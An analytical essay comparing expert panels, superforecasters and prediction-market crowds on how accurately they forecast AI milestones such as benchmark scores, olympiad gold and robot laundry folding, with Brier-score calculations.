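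### The 2022 tournament

XPT ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 experts and superforecasters forecast climate, nuclear and biological risks as well as AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes.

The two groups were about equally accurate on those 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

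The experts did better on AI. The Institute looked at the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved. Three of these results were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

| Result that AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
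|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average, including a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat the three test scores as yes-or-no events, the experts' average Brier score is 0.50 and the superforecasters' is 0.77, where lower is better. Both groups were confident that AI would do worse than it did, and both scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

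These results are consistent with the finding of equal accuracy overall, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. Most of the others were about subjects such as nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule, though there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

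### LEAP's first results

LEAP has existed only since 2025, so most of its questions are still open. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, published the scorecard in October 2026. It mostly covers questions he had answered himself, plus a few well-known forecasts such as ESPAI's date for the mathematics problem. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so fast progress supports his case. He does report his own mistakes, including a revenue forecast that now looks too high.

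The table combines his figures with LEAP's own.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most panelists | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts: 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
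| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | Experts: 10% | Apparently solved in September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most panelists: 4% | 5.7% |

The largest errors were on tests of mathematics and coding. By the end of 2025, AI had scored 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, didn't expect that score until after 2026. He expected 97% in 2030, but AI reached 94% more than three years before then.

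On LiveCodeBench Pro, the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 was 33%. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025, so their forecast was about five years too late. The jump is a little less impressive than it sounds because the test had only 15 problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the earlier models had solved three problems between them, while the new one solved five. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight out of 15.

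Todd has a good explanation for errors like these. He often expected a score to rise by a similar number of points each year. But a model that goes from 2% to 4% has made about as much progress as one that goes from 10% to 20%, since each has doubled its score. A forecaster who sees a score rise by two points one year may predict another two the next, and miss the period when it rises fastest. Todd was also unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number between the old trend and the new one. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

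The panel made a more ordinary mistake about the length of software tasks that models could complete. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that a model could complete 80% of the time took humans an hour and a half. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implied a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a new model, which was already close to the experts' year-end forecast. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought his forecast was on track.

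The LEAP experts were less pessimistic than ESPAI's researchers about a Millennium Prize problem. They put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, which implies a median of about 2037. Their question was easier, because AI only had to help substantially, but their median was still about 11 years too late. Todd himself gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

### Revenue and everyday use

Panels have come closer on how much people use AI and what they pay for it. Superforecasters underestimated revenue, which reached the level they forecast only about five months early. The forecast for AI-assisted work was 4%, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

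That second error can also be measured in time. Murphy and colleagues give the experts' median for AI's share of work in 2030 as 18%. If the share grew by a constant percentage each year from 4% at the end of 2025 to reach that level, it would pass 5.7% in early 2027. By this estimate, the panel's forecast of AI use was a little over a year too slow, compared with about five years for the coding test.

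Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. These forecasts were easier, since "little change" is usually a good guess about a national economy over a year or two. Still, anyone who had assumed from AI's high test scores that it would quickly transform the job market would have been wrong.

Clear cases of excessive optimism are hard to find in the panels' AI forecasts outside robotics. The best example comes from an individual, Todd, who predicted $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. That is probably too high, though he says the outcome should fall within his range of uncertainty. In 2016, researchers surveyed for ESPAI gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2025. That did not happen, which is consistent with their forecast.

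Company leaders made bolder predictions than the panels. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, with what they promised within six months typically taking six to 18 months. This judgement is less rigorous than the rest of his scorecard, because public statements are often vague and people tend to remember the striking ones.

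Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI has the same weakness as a simple count of ESPAI's early successes, because he was writing before the end of 2026. A model can exceed a panel's December forecast in April, which shows that the forecast was too low, but no one can tell that a forecast was too high until December. His selection of questions may also favour subjects where AI has advanced quickly. Neither problem explains away 94% on FrontierMath, but the average LEAP forecast is probably less wrong than the scorecard suggests.

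### Did the experts know more, or were they just more optimistic?

Experts may have forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters in XPT because they knew which tests new models were about to do well on. They may also have done better because they expected more progress in general, and AI happened to advance quickly during that period.

The experts' forecasts for the three test scores look more like general optimism. On MMLU, the experts gave 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and the superforecasters gave 7.2%, or about 1 to 13, so the experts' odds were about 4.3 times as high. They were 2.7 times as high on MATH and 3.1 times on QuALITY. Both groups also thought the QuALITY result was the most likely of the three. The experts' odds were well above the superforecasters' on every test, whereas if they had known something specific about one test, we might expect them to be much more confident about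 that one and to agree with the superforecasters on the others. Three questions are too few to settle the matter, though.

That extra optimism would have cost the experts little if AI had fallen short on all three tests. Their average Brier score would have been 0.10, against 0.02 for the superforecasters. Since AI did achieve all three results, the scores were 0.50 and 0.77. If $f$ is the share of such results that AI achieves, the two groups score equally when

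$$0.50f + 0.10(1-f) = 0.77f + 0.02(1-f)$$

which gives an $f$ of about 0.23. So with these probabilities, experts do better whenever AI achieves more than about a quarter of such results. They didn't have to be good at telling the tests apart.

The climate questions in the same tournament are the best evidence that experts tend to be optimistic about technology. Both experts and superforecasters were much too optimistic, but the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

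The hydrogen and carbon capture experts were largely different people from the AI experts, so a few enthusiasts answering everything can't fully explain the pattern. People may choose a field because they believe in it, or hear more about its successes than its failures. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both areas, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture.

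Superforecasters have also been catching up with experts on AI. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its panelists to rate AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The gap roughly halved in nine months. The two groups' median forecasts for the length of software tasks at the end of 2026 were six minutes apart. Superforecasters presumably couldn't have closed so much of the gap by watching the news if the experts' advantage had depended on years of technical work.

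However, general optimism can be based on knowledge. In 2022, someone who understood that companies were training models with ever more computing power had a good reason to expect higher scores on every test. Their forecasts would show the same pattern as those of someone who was merely enthusiastic. Some of the AI experts in XPT may well have been optimistic for this reason. But working in AI isn't enough to make someone's forecasts accurate, since ESPAI's respondents were all published researchers and their forecasts for mathematics were off by decades.

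On this evidence, experts deserve some credit for expecting fast progress in AI, but little for predicting which milestone would come next. An expert panel's early date for a household robot would be more credible if the panel had also correctly predicted that other robots would disappoint people. An expert who expects every kind of robot to arrive soon will look well informed if robotics speeds up as software did, but will be badly wrong if it falls short of expectations as carbon capture did.

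## How accurate have crowd forecasts been on AI milestones, and do they beat the experts?

Expert panels have mostly underestimated progress in AI software, while crowds have a more mixed record. Metaculus forecasters seem to have slightly overestimated progress in the years before ChatGPT. Since then, crowds have made some of the best and some of the worst forecasts of AI progress.

### Metaculus' record up to 2023

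Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, studied 41 resolved yes-or-no questions about whether an AI development would happen by a given date. To avoid counting forecasts made after the answer became obvious, Dillon scored the crowd a quarter of the way through each question's life. The average Brier score was 0.203, somewhat better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The crowd expected about 17.5 of the developments to happen, and 11 did.

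If the crowd's probabilities were right and the outcomes were independent, there was only a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer. But AI milestones tend to move together. With independent outcomes, the number of developments would have a variance of about 8.3, which is a standard deviation of 2.9. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance is roughly

$$8.3 \times (1 + 40\rho)$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 6.5. The crowd's forecast was too high by about the same amount, and a well-calibrated crowd would overshoot by at least that much about one time in six. So this is weak evidence that Metaculus forecasters were too optimistic, and Dillon describes it the same way.

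Some of the developments failed to happen for mundane reasons. On one question, performance stalled because apparently nobody had tried to improve it. On another, researchers met the technical requirement but didn't submit the work to a journal, which was also required.

On questions about quantities, the crowd was overconfident but not biased in either direction. Of 16 results, eight suggested faster or riskier progress than forecast, and eight suggested the opposite. Only two fell within the middle half of the crowd's forecast range, though about eight should have. Both were counts of research papers, which are fairly easy to extrapolate.

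Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred published a study for Metaculus in May 2023, with 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 about dates or quantities. They were responding to a claim, based on a smaller sample with a Brier score of 0.237, that the site's AI forecasts were close to chance. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.207. A version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records and pushed the result away from 50% scored 0.182.

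A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says either $p$ or $1-p$ has an average Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which equals 0.207 when $p$ is about 71%. So the crowd was about as informative on AI as a calibrated forecaster who answers every question with 71% or 29%. That is clearly better than a coin flip but well short of the crowd's usual standard. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that Metaculus scored 0.126 across all topics, which corresponds to about 85% or 15%.

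The 64 questions were too few to show whether the crowd was well calibrated. In a Metaculus simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The crowd did better on dates and quantities. Its continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, was 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

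Two smaller studies are also consistent with moderate accuracy. Hobbhahn (2022), in *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far*, found decent accuracy and calibration on 22 questions. Javier Prieto studied a tournament with prize money in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) and found no overall bias towards expecting AI progress too early or too late.

Like most research on forecasting, these studies mainly tested short-term forecasts. Half of Dillon's yes-or-no questions lasted 77 days or less. The studies also cover a period when AI was improving more slowly than it has since.

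### How a crowd forecast 2025

A more recent test comes from a survey by the AI Digest, an online publication. Its 421 forecasters were volunteers, mostly recruited through X and the publication's newsletter, so they resembled a prediction platform's crowd more than an expert panel. But 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI. The table shows their forecasts for the end of 2025, as reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

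| Question | Value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
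| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath forecast was less bold than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. Still, the forecasters correctly predicted the size of the large gain that followed. They did worst on Cybench, partly because some thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

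Half of the volunteers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. They also tended to forecast higher test scores, but Epoch AI found that they were no more accurate overall in 2025 than the volunteers who expected such machines later.

The revenue forecast was barely half the true figure, though the error is smaller when measured in time. If revenue grew at a steady percentage rate from $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI considers a better starting figure than the survey's, it passed the forecast $16 billion around the end of July 2025, about five months earlier than the crowd expected. LEAP's superforecasters were off by about as long when they forecast AI companies' revenue for the end of 2026.

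The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The crowd put the probability at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the crowd's average Brier score was about 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

### Two crowds on the same tests

Both crowds and experts made formal forecasts for MATH and MMLU, largely thanks to Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created MATH. In August 2021, the group offered a $5,000 prize pool for each of several questions on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts.

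The Hypermind forecasters expected the best AI score in June 2022 to be 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, as Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which probably made some forecasts too confident. But Steinhardt also commissioned a forecast without this limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record. Samotsvety gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of scoring above 50.3% on MATH even by 2026.

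The MATH error was also partly due to chance. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question was due to be judged. Until then, the best score was about 7%. If the researchers had published one day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023, then compared them with other people's in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The Metaculus crowd's forecasts on the day Steinhardt's forecasts came out were very similar but slightly more aggressive. Both did well. AI reached 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and its MMLU score was at the 66th.

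The Hypermind forecasters had another month and could read Steinhardt's reasoning. They did a little better on MATH, with a narrower range that still contained the result, but the MMLU result was far outside their range. Their median for MMLU had been 72.5% when Steinhardt calculated that just combining two existing techniques would give 74.2%.

Steinhardt, himself an expert, ranked his own forecasts and the Metaculus crowd's about equal at the top, followed by those of XPT's AI experts, XPT's superforecasters and finally Hypermind. Crowds were therefore at both the top and the bottom of his ranking.

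XPT's place in the ranking is less certain because its participants forecast scores for 2024, which weren't yet known, so Steinhardt judged them against Metaculus's August 2023 predictions. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Metaculus was therefore both one of the forecasters being ranked and part of the standard used to rank them. The results have since confirmed that the experts beat the superforecasters, but they can't show that Metaculus would have beaten the experts on the same 2024 questions.

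A few well-informed people can also change how accurate a source looks. One participant in both XPT and Hypermind said in the comments that they had known GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did and had declined to forecast it. Someone willing to use that information could have made either source look prescient.

### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. That was just enough for a gold medal, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025).

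The AI researcher Paul Christiano and the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet publicly on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more (*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano, 2022). A reader opened a market on Manifold, and a single trader soon pushed the price from 58% to 40%. By the end of October 2022, XPT's experts gave the same achievement an 8.6% chance and its superforecasters gave it 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

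On these numbers, the market scored better than all the other forecasters. But one trader can move the price by 18 points soon after a market opens, so such a price hardly reflects the judgement of a crowd. New markets often start near 50%, and a forecast of 50% would have scored better than any of these forecasts.

By July 2025, about 2,900 people had traded on Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The price was 45% a few days before the contest. It jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market later resolved to YES.

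The low price of 45% before the contest may have been reasonable. Epoch AI argues that the medals are weak evidence of progress in AI's abilities, because that year's problems happened to be a poor test. The five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the contest had included a second very hard problem, the same systems might have missed gold.

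This comparison can't include Metaculus forecasters because their main olympiad question required an open-source AI. In October 2024, their median date for such an AI winning gold was July 2026, according to Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*. The systems that won gold in July 2025 weren't open source, so the question stayed open. A month later, the median was 15 August 2026.

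On Metaculus, 42 forecasters predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the international programming olympiad. The question resolved to 3 February 2025, before the crowd's lower quartile of 1 March and almost ten months before its median of 28 November, according to Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022). Two months before the event, the median was January 2026.

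### FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize problems

A crowd of AI Digest volunteers did clearly better than the LEAP expert panel at forecasting AI's score on FrontierMath, though the two forecasts were for different years. Around the start of 2025, the volunteers expected AI to score 40% by the end of that year. After joining LEAP in August 2025, Benjamin Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. The panelists forecast a lower score despite having at least seven more months of information and allowing AI another year to improve.

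This is probably because people who choose to answer an AI forecasting survey in their free time follow the latest models closely and expect a lot from them. LEAP's economists and policy specialists may have paid less attention to a particular mathematics test. A lack of AI knowledge among the experts can't explain the result, since most of the AI Digest volunteers also claimed experience in the field.

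The forecasts for a Millennium Prize problem were closer together, but all were too low. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2027. In summer 2026, the leading forecasters whom Scott Alexander described gave a 5% chance of a solution by the end of that year. AI solved one in September. The experts' Brier score would be 0.81 and the leading forecasters' 0.90, but the experts had an easier question with a later deadline.

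Metaculus also has a question about these problems, but its terms are stricter, requiring the AI to operate independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed publication. Its median date could therefore be a year or more later than LEAP's even if both groups expect AI to find a proof at the same time.

### The forecasts by date

The table lists the forecasts that have a probability to score. For the tests, it gives the probability each source assigned to a result at least as high as the actual one.

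| Outcome | Source | Forecast made | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.3% on MATH by June 2022 | Hypermind | Aug–Sept 2021 | Under 5% | Over 0.90 |
| 69.6% on MATH by June 2023 | Steinhardt | July 2022 | 59% | 0.17 |
| Actual MMLU score in June 2023 | Steinhardt | July 2022 | 34% | 0.44 |
| Actual MATH score in 2024 | XPT experts | By Oct 2022 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Actual MATH score in 2024 | XPT superforecasters | By Oct 2022 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
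| Actual MMLU score in 2024 | XPT experts | By Oct 2022 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Actual MMLU score in 2024 | XPT superforecasters | By Oct 2022 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Manifold | Early 2022 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky | Feb 2022 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano | Feb 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | XPT experts | By Oct 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
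| Olympiad gold by 2025 | XPT superforecasters | By Oct 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Manifold | July 2025 | 45% | 0.30 |
| 40.7% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | AI Digest volunteers | Around Jan 2025 | About 50% | About 0.25 |

The Brier scores for the tests need some care, because the threshold is the score that AI actually reached. For a well-calibrated forecaster, that result is equally likely to fall at any percentile $u$ of their distribution, and the Brier score is $u^2$. The average is therefore

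$$\int_0^1 u^2\,du = \frac{1}{3}$$

so Steinhardt's average of 0.30 is about what good calibration would produce. This measure also always favours the more aggressive forecaster. Someone who had been certain of 100% on every test would score a perfect zero. It can show that the XPT groups expected too little, but it can't catch anyone who expected too much.

### Early surveys and late prices

Manifold's 45% from July 2025 isn't fairly comparable with XPT's 8.6%, because Manifold's traders had seen nearly three more years of progress, including a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard in 2024. The price of 93% after OpenAI's announcement would have a Brier score of 0.005, but the announcement had already mostly settled the question.

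The same problem affects overall track records. Metaculus' Brier score of 0.126 across all topics is an average over each question's life. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives the same crowd a better 0.092 just before questions resolve. A panel that answers only once has no late forecasts to improve its average.

A fair comparison uses the crowd's forecast from the day the survey closed. For the olympiad, the closest available forecast is Manifold's price from early 2022, about eight months before XPT closed. Even a gap of a few weeks can matter. In XPT's first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the top AI score on the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 55%. AI had just reached 50.3%, which many of them had evidently missed, and they later raised their forecasts substantially.

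Frequent updates still help a reader who wants a forecast today. If LEAP's last robotics survey is a year old and Metaculus forecasters revised their dates last week, Metaculus may be the better guide because its forecast is newer. A panel that answered the same question last week might do just as well.

One comparison has matching dates, though nobody yet knows who was right. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, when XPT closed on 31 October 2022, its superforecasters' median date for an "advanced AI" was 2060 and its experts' was 2046. To qualify, a system would have to pass a two-hour Turing test against skilled questioners, answer questions in many expert fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn an old Atari game. On the same day, Metaculus forecasters expected a less demanding kind of AI in 2028 and a more demanding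 one in 2040. Their date for XPT's version would presumably have fallen between those two, and so been earlier than either XPT group's.

Some XPT participants had argued for later dates because they thought Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. Dillon's study gave them some support, but it covered a period of slower AI progress. Correcting Metaculus' forecasts for that bias in 2022 would probably have made them worse.

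### Similar questions with different answers

The olympiad also shows how much depends on a question's wording, since the same results favored YES in one market and NO in another. Manifold's market resolved to YES in 2025. A real-money contract called *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, with about a million dollars of trading, relied on two competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, to show that an AI had won. Its YES shares later sold for a tenth of a cent, despite the gold-level results. On Metaculus, the question about open-source AI was still open.

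Even MATH, a fixed set of problems, had this difficulty. Steinhardt counted 69.6% as the 2023 result, but a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% soon afterwards. The forecasting question excluded calculators, though this rule was in a comment that some forecasters may have missed.

The Manifold market's rules changed too. Its creator altered the deadline in the title from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025", and Christiano later wrote a long clarification about time limits, formal proofs and repeated attempts. Experts in a survey rarely get to debate a question's terms like this, so they may each answer a slightly different question. But some of the crowd's forecasts predate the clarification.

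### How many surprises were there?

Most of the comparable questions concern mathematics. MATH, the olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize problems all became easier for AI as language models got better at reasoning. A forecaster who underestimated that trend would do badly on all four, while one who happened to be very optimistic about it in 2022 would look very skilled.

The 2023 records on MATH and MMLU both came from GPT-4. The MATH result used a version trained further on mathematics problems, while the MMLU result used the model without extra training. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 by six months, both scores would probably have been lower, so they provide much less evidence of forecasting skill than two independent tests would.

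Christiano's bet shows how to measure how much a single result should count. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the medal doubles the odds that Yudkowsky's view is the better one. A failure would have shifted the odds towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. By the same method, Manifold's 40% against the XPT experts' 8.6% shifts the odds towards the market by a factor of almost 5. But Christiano warned against taking such an update at face value, since neither side had thought very carefully about the question. His warning applies even more strongly to a new market with a handful of traders.

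### Do crowds beat the experts?

The crowds were slightly more accurate in these cases. Metaculus did at least as well as Steinhardt on MATH and MMLU, Manifold's early price beat XPT's forecasts, and the AI Digest volunteers beat LEAP's panel on FrontierMath. None of these is a clean test of a crowd against a panel, because Steinhardt is a single expert, the Manifold market was new, and the AI Digest volunteers were often experts.

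Hypermind's results also count strongly against the idea that pooling many people's forecasts is enough to beat a panel. Its forecasters earned money for accuracy but still did worse than unpaid forecasters on Metaculus, and the gap between those two crowds was larger than the gap between Metaculus and any expert in the comparison.

Experts have therefore not been reliably better than crowds at forecasting AI, but the evidence doesn't show that crowds have been reliably better either. Metaculus and the AI Digest volunteers predicted faster progress than the panels did, and for AI software since 2022, their forecasts have mostly been more accurate. In Dillon's sample from before 2022, less happened than Metaculus forecasters expected, so more conservative forecasts would have scored better.

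## Do robot forecasts err in the same direction as software forecasts?

Experts and crowds have mostly predicted that AI software milestones would arrive later than they did. The few forecasts about physical tasks that have come due suggest the opposite error, since researchers predicted dates that were too early. Household robot forecasts therefore may not need to be moved earlier, as they would if forecasters made the same mistake about robots as about software.

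### Folding laundry like a shop worker

In the 2016 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked when a machine would fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Thirty researchers considered the task, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 5.6 years. They answered in May and June 2016, so the date was around the start of 2022. (Asterisk's list gives mid-2021 and compares the machine with the best humans, but the survey asked only about a typical shop worker.)

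Robots can now fold many clothes well, but they are far too slow to meet this test. They take about five times as long as a human even to fold towels, and a shop worker presumably folds faster than most people. DYNA's napkin-folding robot averaged one napkin every 100 seconds.

ESPAI's dates are for feasibility, which can precede a working robot by up to a year. If a company unveiled a fast enough robot tomorrow, the task might have been feasible since December 2025, still almost four years after the forecast date. Several well-funded companies have worked hard on laundry robots, so a lack of effort can't explain the delay.

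One delay of this size is only weak evidence of bias. Suppose the researchers thought a machine had the same chance of succeeding in each year, with a median of 5.6 years. The chance of waiting at least 9.5 years, from mid-2016 to December 2025, would be

$$2^{-9.5/5.6} \approx 0.31$$

so a well-calibrated panel would see a delay this long on nearly one task in three.

Researchers expected machines to fold laundry before they could transcribe accented speech in a noisy room (7.8 years), translate like a fluent amateur (8 years), write simple Python programs (8.2 years) or write a good history essay (9.6 years). They expected only a few tasks, such as winning at poker, to come before laundry. AI can now do all four of the language and coding tasks.

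*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar order in a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. On average, they gave a 58% chance that a machine would fold laundry within ten years and a 49% chance of human-level translation. The nine-point difference would mean little without the 2016 result, because only 16 people answered each question and they disagreed widely. On laundry, a quarter said 27% or less and another quarter said 90% or more.

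By the 2023 round of ESPAI, researchers expected laundry folding later than all four of those language and coding tasks, though they still gave it at least a 50% chance by 2033. ChatGPT launched between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. For laundry, Grace and colleagues found a shift of only 0.7 years, with a margin of error from 3.4 years later to 4.7 years earlier. Researchers evidently didn't see progress in chatbots as much evidence about when machines would fold clothes.

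### LEGO, a road race and truck driving

| Task | Date with a 50% chance, 2016 survey | Average chance by 2029, 2019 survey | Date with a 50% chance, 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | Early 2022 | 58% | By 2033 | Robots are too slow |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Late 2024 | 56% | By 2033 | Probably not met |
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km on two legs | Spring 2028 | – | By 2033 | Forecast date not reached |
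| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | 2027 | – | About 2035 | Forecast date not reached |
| Install the wiring in a new house | – | – | 2040 | Forecast date not reached |

The LEGO task requires a robot with non-specialised hardware to build a set from the pieces and instructions. The 2016 median was 8.4 years, or late 2024, earlier than the 2026 date in Asterisk's list. In October 2025, Metaculus' question about a machine that merely matches a kindergartner at LEGO was still open. The experts were therefore probably too early here as well, though by less than on laundry.

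The forecast for the race, which is run on city streets, could err in the opposite direction. The forecast date is spring 2028, so nobody can say yet that the panel was too optimistic. If a robot wins such a race before then, the panel will have predicted too late a date, as it did for software. Researchers moved this date about three and a half years earlier between 2022 and 2023, the only clear change among the three robot tasks from 2016. But running is a poor guide to housework, because the robot doesn't have to handle objects and its makers can choose a clear course and practise on it.

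In 2016, researchers expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027, 11 years away. In the 2023 ranking that Grace and colleagues published, truck driving falls between two tasks that each had a median forecast of 12 years. Researchers therefore thought the goal was slightly further away than before, even after seven years of work on self-driving vehicles.

The 2023 answers also suggest that researchers still underestimated how hard physical work is for machines relative to mental work. They expected a machine to wire a house in 2040 and to solve a famous open problem in mathematics ten years later. AI solved such a problem in 2026, while robots still struggle to put away cutlery. The jobs researchers most often named as among the last for machines to take over were in computing and mathematics, and construction and repair work was not among the top five categories.

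Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Skills that come easily to a small child can be harder for a machine than skills that adults find difficult. The researchers in these surveys must have heard of the paradox, but they made too little allowance for it in their forecasts.

### Crowds have almost no robot record yet

The main crowd forecasts about household robots are still open, and some may stay open until 2030.

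The question closest to being resolved is whether Tesla will put its Optimus robot on sale by 31 December 2026. With less than four weeks left, the answer will probably be no. If so, Kalshi's 17% forecast from June would have a Brier score of 0.03, Polymarket's 9% from August would score 0.01, and Polymarket's July peak of 33% would score 0.11. These scores are good, but the question was easy, and anyone who assumed that new robots always arrive late would have scored even better.

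Questions about whether a chore robot is "on sale" can also be hard to settle. For example, a company might sell a robot that does the dishes under the control of a remote operator. Unless the rules mention teleoperation, two reasonable judges could reach different answers.

Until more questions close, the crowds' revisions roughly indicate where they thought they had been wrong. During 2025, Manifold's price for a household robot fell more than the passage of time would explain, and Metaculus forecasters came to expect fewer domestic humanoids and a later diaper-changing robot. Then in 2026, Metaculus forecasters became much more optimistic about a cheap robot that learns from video. So the crowds apparently came to think they had been too optimistic in 2024 and too cautious in 2025.

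### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that forecasters often confuse the speed of research with the speed of hype, large-scale deployment or economic change. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. Many readers thought the dates were very pessimistic. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up well but were a little too optimistic overall.

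| Robot that Brooks described in 2018 | Earliest date he gave | His assessment in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets around almost any US home, in the lab | 2026 | Nobody has demonstrated it |
| The same robot as an expensive product | 2030 | Date in danger |
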